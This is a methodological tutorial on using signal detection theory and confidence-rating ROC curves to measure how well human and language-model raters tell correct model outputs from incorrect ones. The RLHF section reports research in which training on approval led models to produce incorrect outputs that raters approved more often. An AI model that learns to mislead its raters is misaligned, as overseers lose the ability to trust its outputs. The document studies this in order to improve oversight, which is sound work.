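# Confidence-rating ROC curves and the equal-variance assumption in studies of how accurately raters judge model outputs

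## How signal detection theory describes a rater's approvals

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people sort cases into two kinds when noisy evidence makes them easy to confuse. It separates how well someone can tell the two kinds apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other, whereas a plain accuracy score combines these. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. People who check the output of AI systems face the same kind of task, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the theory to treat human oversight as the detection of inaccurate or unfair outputs.

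Signal detection theory entered psychology in the 1950s. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) analysed how observers detect a light against a uniform background. James Egan extended the approach to recognition memory in a 1958 technical report, and David Green and John Swets set out the whole theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

### Hits and false alarms

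Suppose a developer wants to know whether people can tell a language model's correct programs from its incorrect ones. The developer takes 1,000 programs that pass a thorough set of tests and 1,000 that fail, shuffles them, and asks a rater to approve or reject each one without seeing the test results. The rater approves 933 of the correct programs and 309 of the incorrect ones. (Nobody would sit through 2,000 programs, but large numbers keep the arithmetic clean.)

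Approving a correct output is a hit, and the hit rate H is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, here 0.933. Approving an incorrect output is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves, here 0.309. The rejections add no information, because subtracting the approvals from the totals gives the 67 rejected correct programs and the 691 rejected incorrect ones. So a study with yes/no verdicts yields two numbers for each rater, however many outputs the rater sees.

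The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F each mean little alone, because a rater who approves everything has a perfect hit rate. The overall approval rate can't replace them, since it also depends on how many outputs were correct. With half the programs correct, this rater approves 62% of all programs. If 70% were correct, the same H and F would produce 75% approval.

Papers on AI oversight differ in which kind of output they treat as the signal, so a reader has to check this before comparing figures. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the convention above, in which a person who follows correct AI advice scores a hit and one who follows incorrect advice scores a false alarm. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, do the reverse and count a hit when a language model rater rejects a flawed recommendation. In *Measuring the Human Contribution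 When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a hit is likewise an error that a test candidate corrects. This convention is an old one in industrial inspection, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that inspectors treat the unacceptable item as the signal.

When errors are the signal, the reported hit rate equals 1 − F and the reported false-alarm rate equals 1 − H. This swaps and reverses the axes on a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate. The slope of that graph in z-score units, which later serves as the test of equal variance, becomes its reciprocal. A reader who misses the switch will conclude that the wrong kind of output has the wider spread.

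### Apparent correctness and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that a rater's impression of an output is a matter of degree, even when the verdict is yes or no. After reading a program and perhaps running tests, the rater has some sense of how correct it looks. This impression varies a good deal among correct outputs and among incorrect ones, because some correct programs look clumsy, some incorrect ones look immaculate, and the rater's attention wanders. The correct outputs therefore produce a distribution of impressions, and the incorrect outputs produce another that is lower on average but overlaps the first.

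The rater approves an output if its apparent correctness is above some point on this scale, called the criterion. H is the proportion of the correct distribution that lies above the criterion, and F is the proportion of the incorrect distribution that lies above it. On this account, a false alarm can occur without a lapse or a blind guess, because some incorrect outputs look correct enough to be approved.

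Lowering the criterion makes the rater more lenient, which increases both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it decreases both. A rater can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the distributions overlap less. Sensitivity measures how little they overlap. It depends on both the rater and the outputs, so the same person may be very sensitive to one model's mistakes and barely sensitive to another's.

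Many factors shift a criterion without changing sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. A rater who faces serious consequences for approving a broken program, and minor ones for rejecting a sound one, does best with a strict criterion. The criterion should be stricter still when more of the programs are broken.

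Apparent correctness has no natural zero, so only the relative positions of the distributions and the criterion matter. If every output, right or wrong, starts to look better by the same amount while the rater's standard stays fixed, H and F change exactly as they would if the rater had relaxed the standard. Researchers cannot use yes/no verdicts to distinguish the two cases, and "leniency" in the signal detection sense covers both.

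### Calculating d′ and c

The simplest version of the theory takes both distributions to be normal, with the same standard deviation. Two formulas then turn H and F into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), and a measure of where the criterion lies, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z(p) gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

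The formulas can be derived by setting the mean of the incorrect distribution to 0, the mean of the correct distribution to d′, both standard deviations to 1, and the criterion to k. The share of incorrect outputs above k then has a z-score of −k, and the share of correct outputs above k has a z-score of d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′, the distance between the means. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, the criterion's signed distance from the midpoint between the means. The rater leans towards approval if c is negative and towards rejection if it is positive. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses this reading. Chen and colleagues treat errors as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in their work indicates a tendency to reject.

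For the rater of the 2,000 programs, z(0.933) is 1.50 and z(0.309) is −0.50. That gives d′ = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00 and c = −(1.50 − 0.50)/2 = −0.50. On average, correct programs look two standard deviations better than incorrect ones, and the rater's line is half a standard deviation to the lenient side of the midpoint.

Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which AI advice contradicted a person's first judgement. People adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The calculation is crude because it combines quite different people and tasks, but it agrees with Berger and colleagues' own conclusion that people discriminated poorly between good and bad advice and took too little of it.

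A hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, which is a problem in small studies. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of outputs of each kind, before calculating the rates.

### Why training on approval raises the stakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings. An incorrect output that looks correct receives the same reward as one that is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that raters approved more incorrect outputs after such training than before. Such a rise in F could mean that incorrect outputs have become harder to distinguish from correct ones, so sensitivity has dropped. Stricter raters would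 then reject more correct outputs along with the incorrect ones, and what raters need is more time, better tools or more expertise. But the rise could also mean that raters now approve more outputs of both kinds, in which case a higher cut-off would bring F back down without reducing sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues make the same point about language models as raters, and their experiment shows that accuracy alone can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of the steps behind the choice. The models' accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with a detailed walkthrough. They still caught nearly every flawed recommendation, but they rejected 60% of the sound ones instead of 39%. d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion shifted towards rejection.

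That reading is plausible, but it depends on very few judgements. The share of flawed recommendations that were approved fell from 1.4% to zero, and the z-score for a rate of zero depends entirely on the half-count correction. If the share had stayed at 1.4%, the same increase in wrongful rejections would have put d′ at about 1.9, and the result would have looked like a loss of sensitivity as well.

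### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F as the criterion moves from strict to lenient and the two distributions stay fixed. Each point on the curve is the pair of rates at one criterion. The table gives points for a rater with a d′ of 2 who judges equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. The criterion is in standard deviations above the mean of the incorrect outputs.

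| Criterion | F | H | c | Outputs approved | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | +1.0 | 26% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.69 | +0.5 | 38% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.93 | −0.5 | 62% | 81% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | −1.0 | 74% | 74% |

Every row has the same sensitivity, yet the approval rate nearly triples from top to bottom and accuracy changes by ten points. The ratio H/F, which eyewitness researchers long used to compare police line-up procedures, drops from about 22 to about 2. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, object to the ratio because it changes with leniency even when sensitivity stays the same. They write that points on one ROC curve differ only in leniency, whereas a higher curve means better discrimination, because the hit rate is higher at any given false-alarm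 rate.

The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the rater approves nothing, to the top right, where the rater approves everything. If the rater has no sensitivity, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. Greater sensitivity bows the curve towards the top left, where H is 1 and F is 0.

### Why one cut-off cannot test equal variance

The formula for d′ depends on the assumption that impressions of correct and incorrect outputs have the same standard deviation. There is no obvious reason why they should. A model's correct answers might all look much alike while its mistakes range from absurd to very persuasive, or the other way round. If the standard deviations differ, d′ changes with the rater's leniency even though the distributions stay the same.

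Yes/no verdicts cannot be used to test the equal-variance assumption. They give two rates, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and the equal-variance model has two parameters, d′ and c. For any H and F strictly between 0 and 1, some d′ and c fit them perfectly, so no result could count against the model.

The hit and false-alarm rates of the rater of the 2,000 programs are consistent with many combinations of mean and standard deviation for the correct outputs. If the standard deviation is 1 for the incorrect outputs and σ for the correct ones, the false-alarm rate of 0.309 puts the criterion at 0.5, and the hit rate of 0.933 puts the mean of the correct outputs 1.5σ above it. That mean could be 2.0 with σ = 1, 2.375 with σ = 1.25, or 1.7 with σ = 0.8. All three combinations fit the observed rates exactly but predict different hit rates at any other criterion. At a stricter criterion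 of 1.5, where F falls to 0.07, the hit rate would be 0.69 if the standard deviations are equal, 0.76 if σ is 1.25, and 0.60 if σ is 0.8. A yes/no study can't distinguish between the three ROC curves because it observes only the one point they share.

The ambiguity can reverse a comparison between people. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, imagine two people in a memory test. Tim recognises 90% of the objects he saw earlier but also claims to recognise 50% of the new ones, while John's rates are 80% and 15%. John scores higher on every standard index, including d′. But they built the example so that Tim has the better memory, which the original yes/no data could not have revealed. When Tim answers as cautiously as John, his rates are 85% and 10%, both better than John's.

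In other fields, the equal-variance assumption has fit the data poorly where researchers have been able to test it. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, called it "a restrictive assumption not supported by data". He was writing about psychological experiments and practical diagnosis, so his conclusion is a reason to doubt the assumption for raters of model outputs, but it doesn't show that the assumption fails for them.

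Adding a second criterion brings the number of observed rates to four, while the equal-variance model has only three parameters (d′ and the two criterion positions), so one degree of freedom is left to test the model's fit. A researcher could get the extra rates by rerunning the whole study with instructions to be stricter, but asking raters how sure they are takes less work, since graded answers provide several criteria at once.

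## Building an ROC curve from graded ratings

A rater who gives an output a 4 on a five-level scale has in effect judged it at every possible cut-off, approving it if a 4 is enough and rejecting it if a 5 is required. *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* states the assumption for a six-level memory scale. If the person had set the boundary for "yes" just below the top level, the share of yes answers would have equalled the share of top ratings. The researcher never observes those yes/no answers, but rating each output once is enough to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cut-off.

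### From ratings to points

In an invented example, a rater judges 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs on a scale from 5 ("certainly correct") to 1 ("certainly incorrect"). The researcher counts the ratings at each level, separately for correct and incorrect outputs, and keeps a running total from 5, the strictest level, down to 1. Dividing each total by 200 gives H for the correct outputs and F for the incorrect outputs, with the cut-off at that level.

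| Level | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Running total, correct | Running total, incorrect | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 21 | 75 | 21 | 0.105 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 72 | 41 | 147 | 62 | 0.31 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 41 | 58 | 188 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 11 | 48 | 199 | 168 | 0.84 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

If only a 5 counts as approval, the rater approves 75 correct outputs and 21 incorrect ones. Counting 4s as well adds 72 correct outputs and 41 incorrect ones, which moves the point up and to the right. The bottom row is always (1, 1) because every output gets at least a 1. A scale with k levels therefore gives k − 1 informative points, here four, and the curve runs through them from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

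The curve depends only on the order of the rating levels, so relabeling them 10, 7, 6, 2 and 0 would not change it. It therefore does not measure calibration, the match between stated and actual probabilities. A rater whose "90% sure" outputs are correct only 60% of the time can have an excellent ROC curve, provided that outputs with lower ratings are correct even less often.

The four points are not independent, because the 75 top ratings for correct outputs count towards every hit rate in the table. They can still be used to check the equal-variance model, which is impossible with a single point. The model implies the same d′ at every cut-off, apart from sampling error, but calculating d′ separately at each one gives 0.93, 1.12, 1.30 and 1.58.

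Instead of building a curve, some researchers convert graded answers into a weighted score, with full marks for a confident right answer and half marks for a hesitant one. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* (Whiteford, Goh and colleagues, 2023) examines a listening test scored this way. Listeners judge whether a melody differs from one they have just heard, on five levels from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Someone who gets all 36 trials right but never chooses a "definitely" answer scores 18, half the maximum. One participant scored a middling 20.5 but had a d′ of 2.44, among the five highest of 75. Another scored 17.5 with a d′ of zero, having answered "different" only twice, once rightly and once wrongly. The weighted score mixes sensitivity with confidence, as would an average of raters' scores for model outputs.

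### Response formats

Ratings on a single scale from "certainly incorrect" to "certainly correct" need no further processing. The one awkward choice is whether to offer a middle level. In the table above, the rater approves 31% of incorrect outputs if a 3 counts as rejection and 60% if it counts as approval. The curve is the same either way, but researchers who also want to report approval rates should use an even number of levels or fix the cut-off beforehand.

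Many studies ask for a verdict first and then for confidence in that verdict. The researcher combines the two answers into a single scale. With three levels of confidence, the scale runs from approval with high, medium and low confidence to rejection with low, medium and high confidence. These six levels give five points on the ROC curve. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the general rule that n levels of confidence produce 2n − 1 points. Only the middle point can be computed from the verdicts alone. A rater who has just rejected a program may read "How confident are you?" as a question about the program, so the second question needs careful wording.

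When people give their confidence as a probability from 0 to 100, they use only some of the available values. Given a 99-point scale in a memory test, many answer in multiples of five. Researchers usually group the answers into a few bands before fitting a model. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. Eight of the datasets had continuous confidence scales, which they reduced to three levels each. In one of the eight, each participant had completed only 32 trials, so many bands would have been empty if the scale had been divided more finely.

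The number of levels seems to matter little. In *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity*, listeners rated barely audible tones on six levels, from high confidence that a tone was absent to high confidence that it was present. Their ratings resembled those from a continuous scale, and people seemed to use the six-level scale more consistently. Memory researchers have found a similar relation between confidence and accuracy on scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points.

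If a study has no confidence ratings, response times may be a usable substitute. Miyoshi and colleagues treated a quick "yes" as confident and a slow "yes" as doubtful, then built curves from the times in the usual way. They summarised each curve with d_a, a measure similar to d′ that allows unequal variances. It averaged 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and the two estimates correlated at 0.88 across individuals. But these were rapid judgements about simple images. Checking a program can take ten minutes, and a rater may finish sooner because the error is obvious or because the program is short, so the method needs new testing before anyone uses it on model outputs.

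### When a quality score can stand in for confidence

Much existing feedback on language models consists of Likert scores, which rate quality or agreement on a numbered scale. A researcher can cumulate these scores as above. The resulting curve shows how well *quality ratings* separate correct from incorrect outputs. It measures the rater's sensitivity to correctness only if outputs that seem more correct to the rater get higher scores.

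The exact wording of the rating question may matter little. In research on news judgements, Americans who rated the same mix of real and invented headlines separated the two about equally well whether they were asked about accuracy, reliability, trustworthiness or being real rather than fake. For a typical person, the rating also had a correlation above 0.9 with a folded-out confidence scale. Asking how "manipulative" a headline was produced higher confidence, perhaps because a true headline can be manipulative too.

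Results from six-point and seven-point scales were similar, but people who had to choose between "real" and "fake" appeared better at telling headlines apart than people who used a scale. This may be an artefact of scoring, because a hesitant correct answer got only partial credit on a graded scale but full credit on a binary one.

All of those questions, except perhaps "manipulative", are close to asking whether a headline is true, and a headline has few other qualities to rate, whereas a program or a long answer has many. A rater might give 3 out of 5 for quality both to a well-documented program with a bug they found and to a correct program that nobody could maintain. The rater could tell which program was correct, but the identical scores don't show it. This problem is most serious when a study compares models before and after training on human feedback. If training improves the other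 qualities of incorrect outputs more than those of correct ones, quality scores will separate the two kinds less well even if raters spot the same errors. Asking some of the raters to judge both correctness and quality would show whether quality scores are a fair substitute in a given study.

### Type 1 and type 2 curves

Everything so far concerns what psychologists call the type 1 curve, which describes how well a rater separates correct from incorrect outputs. Confidence ratings can also produce a type 2 curve, which describes how well a rater can tell their own right verdicts from their wrong ones. Its hit rate is the share of right verdicts that the rater gives with high confidence, and its false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence.

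The same 400 ratings produce both curves. Suppose the rater approves outputs at level 4 or 5 and rejects the rest. Then 285 verdicts are right (147 approvals of correct outputs and 138 rejections of incorrect ones) and 115 are wrong. If levels 5 and 1 express high confidence, the rater is highly confident in 107 of the right verdicts and 22 of the wrong ones, so the first type 2 point is (0.19, 0.375). Adding the medium-confidence levels, 4 and 2, gives (0.64, 0.80). The type 1 curve is higher, with a hit rate of 0.94 at a false-alarm rate of 0.60. Anyone who mistook the type 2 curve for the type 1 curve would think this rater was much worse at judging outputs than they are.

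The opposite error is also possible. A poor judge of outputs who knows which verdicts were guesses can have a good type 2 curve, while an excellent judge who is equally confident in every verdict has a type 2 curve on the diagonal. Papers on language models often report an area under the curve for "confidence" without making clear which type of curve they mean. Readers can tell by checking whether the researchers sorted the confidence ratings by the status of the output or by whether the verdict was correct.

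A type 2 curve that pools approvals and rejections is also weak because it depends on how a rater's confidence in one verdict relates to confidence in the other. Maniscalco and Lau work out a case with a d′ of 2 and an unbiased verdict. If the rater requires equally strong evidence for a sure approval and a sure rejection, the type 2 hit rate is 0.59 at a false-alarm rate of 0.14. If the rater requires less evidence for a sure approval than for a sure rejection, the hit rate can fall to 0.54 at the same false-alarm rate, even though the impressions behind the verdicts are identical.

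Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) report a more extreme case in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked six language models to judge whether a word had come from the user or from the model itself, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When Llama 3.3, one of the larger models, received feedback on its answers, its confidence predicted its accuracy better on the user's words. But its type 2 area over all words fell below chance, because its confidence differed between the two sources.

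Merging verdicts with confidence also lets type 2 ability into the type 1 curve. The strictest point in the 400-rating table shows how. Of the rater's 147 approvals of correct outputs, 75 are at level 5, a share of 0.51. Of the 62 approvals of incorrect outputs, 21 are at level 5, a share of 0.34. Multiplying these shares by the hit rate and false-alarm rate for the verdicts recovers the strictest point:

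0.735 × 0.51 = 0.375 and 0.31 × 0.34 = 0.105

If the rater gave the same verdicts but chose confidence ratings arbitrarily, giving a 5 to 51% of both correct and incorrect approvals, the strictest point would become (0.16, 0.375), which lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to the verdict's own point. This would lower the curve and make the rater appear less sensitive, even though the verdicts are unchanged. For this reason Maniscalco and Lau, following earlier work, call the merged curve a "pseudo type 1" curve.

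Noise in the confidence ratings affects the curve's shape as well as its height. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials in which the two distributions had equal variance, but confidence was noisy after rejections and exact after approvals, in the terms used here. When they fitted the unequal-variance model, they got a slope of 0.75, as if impressions of correct outputs varied a third more than impressions of incorrect ones. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake, because data from a truly unequal-variance model can look like a difference in the quality of confidence reports.

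In the 11 detection datasets, d′ from the verdicts alone averaged 1.85, while d_a from the merged curve averaged 1.43. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that people's confidence often carries less information than the standard model assumes, which would help explain the lower d_a. A single scale may not avoid this problem, since a rater may decide on a verdict first and then pick a level.

### Empty levels and raters who use only the end points

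Most real tables are less well filled than the one above. If nobody uses a level for either kind of output, two points on the curve coincide and the researcher has one fewer distinct point. If only one kind of output lacks ratings at a level, the curve takes a horizontal or vertical step there, which is not a problem in itself. But if a running total is zero or equals the full number of outputs at one of the cut-offs, the rate there is exactly 0 or 1 and needs a correction, as in a yes/no study.

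Whiteford and colleagues replaced rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. Another option is to add 1/k of a rating to every level for each kind of output, where k is the number of levels. This extends the half-count correction for yes/no data.

The choice of correction affects the ends of the curve. In the table, one correct output received a 1, so the most lenient hit rate is 0.995 and its z-score is 2.58. If that output had received a 2, the hit rate would have been 1, and the z-score would have been 2.81 under the first correction and 3.09 under the second. One rating out of 400, together with an arbitrary rule, therefore moves the last point by up to half a standard deviation. The problem is worse in small samples. The melody part of the music test has five "same" and five "different" trials, so the first correction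 caps d′ at 2.56 for a perfect score, however good the listener is. It is often better to merge rarely used rating levels before the analysis. Methods that don't use z-scores of the observed rates, such as joining the points with straight lines, need no correction.

A rater who uses only the two end points of a graded scale is in effect answering a yes/no question. Whiteford and colleagues excluded one such participant, who answered every trial with full confidence, from the slope analysis. Excluding one person in 75 hardly matters, but if many raters respond this way, excluding them removes the most confident people from the sample, who may also differ from the others in sensitivity.

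Language models can be much worse in this respect. Ranjan and colleagues could not calculate the association between confidence and accuracy in about 5,190 of 9,600 cases, because the model had been right every time, wrong every time, or equally confident throughout. One version of Google's Gemma 3 attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Researchers who plan to use language models as raters should therefore check the spread of ratings in a pilot before relying on the curve. Payment schemes can also push human raters towards the ends of the scale.

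### Pooling raters with different criteria

Studies of model outputs often collect a few ratings from each of many people. Pooling these ratings to draw one curve can place it too low, because people use the scale differently, and one person may give a 4 where another would give a 5. Pooled points are averages of the individual raters' points, and because an ROC curve normally bows upwards, the average of two points on it lies below it.

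Pooling ratings from raters with different standards can greatly reduce the measured d′. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (F = 0.02, H = 0.50) and the other lenient (F = 0.50, H = 0.98). If each judges the same number of outputs, their pooled rates are F = 0.26 and H = 0.74, which give a d′ of about 1.3, roughly a third lower than either rater's own. Such differences in standards are common. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, cite evidence that people's criteria in memory tests vary reliably with personality. Language models can differ even more. In the experiments by Ranjan and colleagues, the odds of a higher confidence rating differed about 40-fold between the most and the least confident model.

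It is safer to draw a curve for each rater and then average the resulting measures, as Whiteford and colleagues did. This requires many outputs per rater. With 36 trials per person in their study, individual slopes ranged from 0 to 1.57, and much of that spread must be due to chance. When a study has only a few ratings per person, the researcher can at least have the same raters judge outputs from every training condition. Otherwise, greater variation among the raters in one condition could be mistaken for a drop in sensitivity.

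### Whether rating scales add noise of their own

A single rater's criteria may also shift from one output to the next. This affects pooled data in much the same way as differences between raters, but drawing a separate curve for each rater does not remove it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that standard signal detection theory is wrong to treat the criterion as fixed, because people have to hold it in memory. A graded scale gives them several criteria to remember.

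Their model adds a variance for the criterion, σ_c², to the variance of the evidence. If the incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correct ones a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the ROC curve in z-scores becomes

z(H) = μ / √(σ² + σ_c²) + z(F) × √(1 + σ_c²) / √(σ² + σ_c²)

With equal variances and a μ of 2, a criterion that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the observed d′ to 1.79, and a standard deviation of 1 reduces it to 1.41. Criterion noise also moves the slope towards 1, so it can partly hide a real difference in variance. The line remains straight despite this noise, so a straight line is not evidence that the criteria were stable.

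Benjamin and colleagues point to several odd results that such noise would explain. In a number of older experiments, the point from a yes/no task lay slightly above the curve from ratings, and the gap tended to grow with the number of rating levels. They also cite a memory experiment in which people discriminated best with yes/no answers, less well with four levels and worst with eight. To measure the noise directly, they asked people to judge groups of one, two or four words at a time. Averaging over more words should reduce the noise in the evidence but not the noise in the criterion. In the best-fitting model, a substantial share of the variability came from the criterion.

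Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed those data and found very little criterion noise. They also ran a new experiment that combined ratings with a task in which people picked one of four alternatives. Picking the strongest candidate requires no criterion, so comparing the two tasks should reveal any noise that the rating scale adds. Again they found almost none. Benjamin disputed the conclusions and the new data in a comment titled *Where is the criterion noise in recognition? (Almost) everyplace you look*. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) replied in the same journal, in a paper also titled *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory*.

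More recent work tends to support Kellen and colleagues on the practical question. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a simulation study of memory measures, accepts their finding that noisy criteria have very little effect and recommends collecting confidence ratings. That seems right for most purposes, since researchers cannot test the equal-variance assumption with yes/no data, and being able to test it is worth a small loss of measured sensitivity. But the dispute is about recognising words, and raters may find it much harder to hold a standard steady over a long afternoon of code review.

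Researchers could measure the noise for model outputs too. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) proposes having people rate the same stimuli more than once. Any disagreement between two ratings of the same stimulus must come from inside the observer, and in the paper's simulations the pattern of disagreement was enough to separate noise in the evidence from noise in the criteria. The method is easier to apply when the rater is a language model, because it can judge the same output repeatedly in fresh conversations, whereas a person would probably remember a program on the second viewing.

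Asking raters for a verdict before their confidence allows an easier check. If the point for the verdicts lies clearly above a smooth curve through the other points, the confidence ratings contain noise that the verdicts do not, either because the boundaries between ratings shift or because raters are poor at telling which of their verdicts are right. The researcher should then be cautious about interpreting the curve's slope.

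## The unequal-variance model and how to test it

The rise in d′ across the cut-offs of the 400-rating table could be due to sampling error. It could also occur because impressions of correct and incorrect outputs differ in spread as well as in average, which a small extension of the equal-variance model allows. The second explanation is correct here, because the table's invented counts come from a model with unequal spreads.

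### Deriving the slope

As in the derivation of d′, the incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a criterion at k gives z(F) = −k. Now let the correct outputs have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The criterion lies μ − k below their mean, which is (μ − k)/σ in units of their own standard deviation, so z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Replacing −k with z(F) gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

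Under the unequal-variance model, the zROC, which is the ROC curve with both rates converted to z-scores, is a straight line. Its slope s is 1/σ, the standard deviation for incorrect outputs divided by the standard deviation for correct ones. A slope of 1 means equal variance. A slope above 1 means that incorrect outputs vary more in how correct they look, and a slope below 1 means that correct outputs vary more.

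The table's counts come from a model with μ = 1 and σ = 0.8, so the slope is 1.25. When the rater relaxes the criterion enough to raise z(F) by 1, z(H) rises by 1.25, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) grows by 0.25.

Two standard deviations also mean two possible units for sensitivity. In the table's model, the means are 1 apart in the units of the incorrect outputs but 1.25 apart in the units of the correct ones. The measure d_a settles this by dividing μ by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

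d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2) = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The second form gives d_a from just the slope and any one point on the line. For the table's model, d_a is 1.10. If the slope is 1, d_a equals d′.

The area under the fitted curve, A_z, follows from imagining a random pair of outputs, one correct and one incorrect. The difference in their apparent correctness is normal with a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ². The chance that this difference is positive is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal function, the reverse of z. In terms of d_a,

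A_z = Φ(d_a/√2)

which is 0.78 here. In 78% of such pairs, the correct output would look better to the rater than the incorrect one.

Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, points out that stretching or squeezing the evidence scale without changing the order of the impressions leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The normality assumption is therefore weaker than it sounds, since the model requires only that some such rescaling would make both distributions normal at once. This seems fairly safe to assume for rating data. Hanley (1996) reports that two investigators looked for cases in which the model would give seriously misleading results and found none.

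### Where the fitted curve crosses the diagonal

A drawback of the model is that the fitted line must cross the diagonal, where H equals F, unless its slope is exactly 1. The lines cross at z(F) = μ/(σ − 1), and on one side of that point the rater would approve a larger share of the incorrect outputs than of the correct ones. On ordinary axes, the curve dips below the diagonal near one corner, in what researchers call a hook.

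The curve for the table's model crosses the diagonal at z(F) = −5, a false-alarm rate of about three in ten million, which is too low to observe. But the hook can be much larger when sensitivity is low. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, values that Miyoshi and colleagues use as an illustration, the curve crosses at z(F) = 1 and lies below the diagonal for all false-alarm rates above 0.84.

The hook arises because the wider distribution is higher than the narrower one at both extremes. When σ is 1.5, the worst-looking outputs are more likely to be correct than incorrect, assuming equal numbers of each. A rater who made ideal use of the evidence would approve them along with the best-looking ones, which is an absurd description of how people check programs. The model therefore needs the added assumption that people respond to apparent correctness itself and not to the odds it implies. Swets accepts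 this as a flaw in the theory but notes that the distortions are usually small and confined to the edges of the graph.

The crossing point is worth calculating after every fit. If it falls within the range of false-alarm rates that the raters produced, the researcher should check the raw points there before trusting the curve. When σ is below 1, the hook is at the strict end, where the outputs that look best are more often incorrect. A model trained to win approval could conceivably produce such mistakes, so a hook at this end doesn't necessarily mean the fit is bad.

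### Fitting the model to ratings

The standard way to estimate the slope is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. For a five-level scale, the model has six parameters: μ, σ and the four criteria. Given values for these, it predicts the share of correct and incorrect outputs that will get each rating. For example, with criteria at 0.5 and 1.25 around level 4, the table's model predicts that 20.3% of incorrect outputs and 35.7% of correct ones will get a 4. With 200 outputs of each kind, that is about 41 and 71, close to the 41 and 72 in the table.

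If n_j and m_j are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs rated j, and q_j and p_j are the predicted shares, the quantity to maximise is

log L = Σ [n_j × log(q_j) + m_j × log(p_j)]

This model is a form of ordinal probit regression, a standard method for predicting an ordered outcome. The outcome is the rating, and the predictor is whether the output is correct. The criteria are the cut-points between rating levels, and the coefficient of the predictor is μ. The standard version assumes equal variances, so its coefficient is d′. The unequal-variance model also lets the standard deviation depend on the predictor, which some statistical packages offer as a "scale" term. *The ROC Toolbox* (Koen, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) provides free code that fits the same model from the table of counts.

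Miyoshi and colleagues used this procedure for each person in their 11 datasets, after adding a small constant to every cell to keep the search stable. It still failed to converge for 23 of about 1,200 people, whom they excluded.

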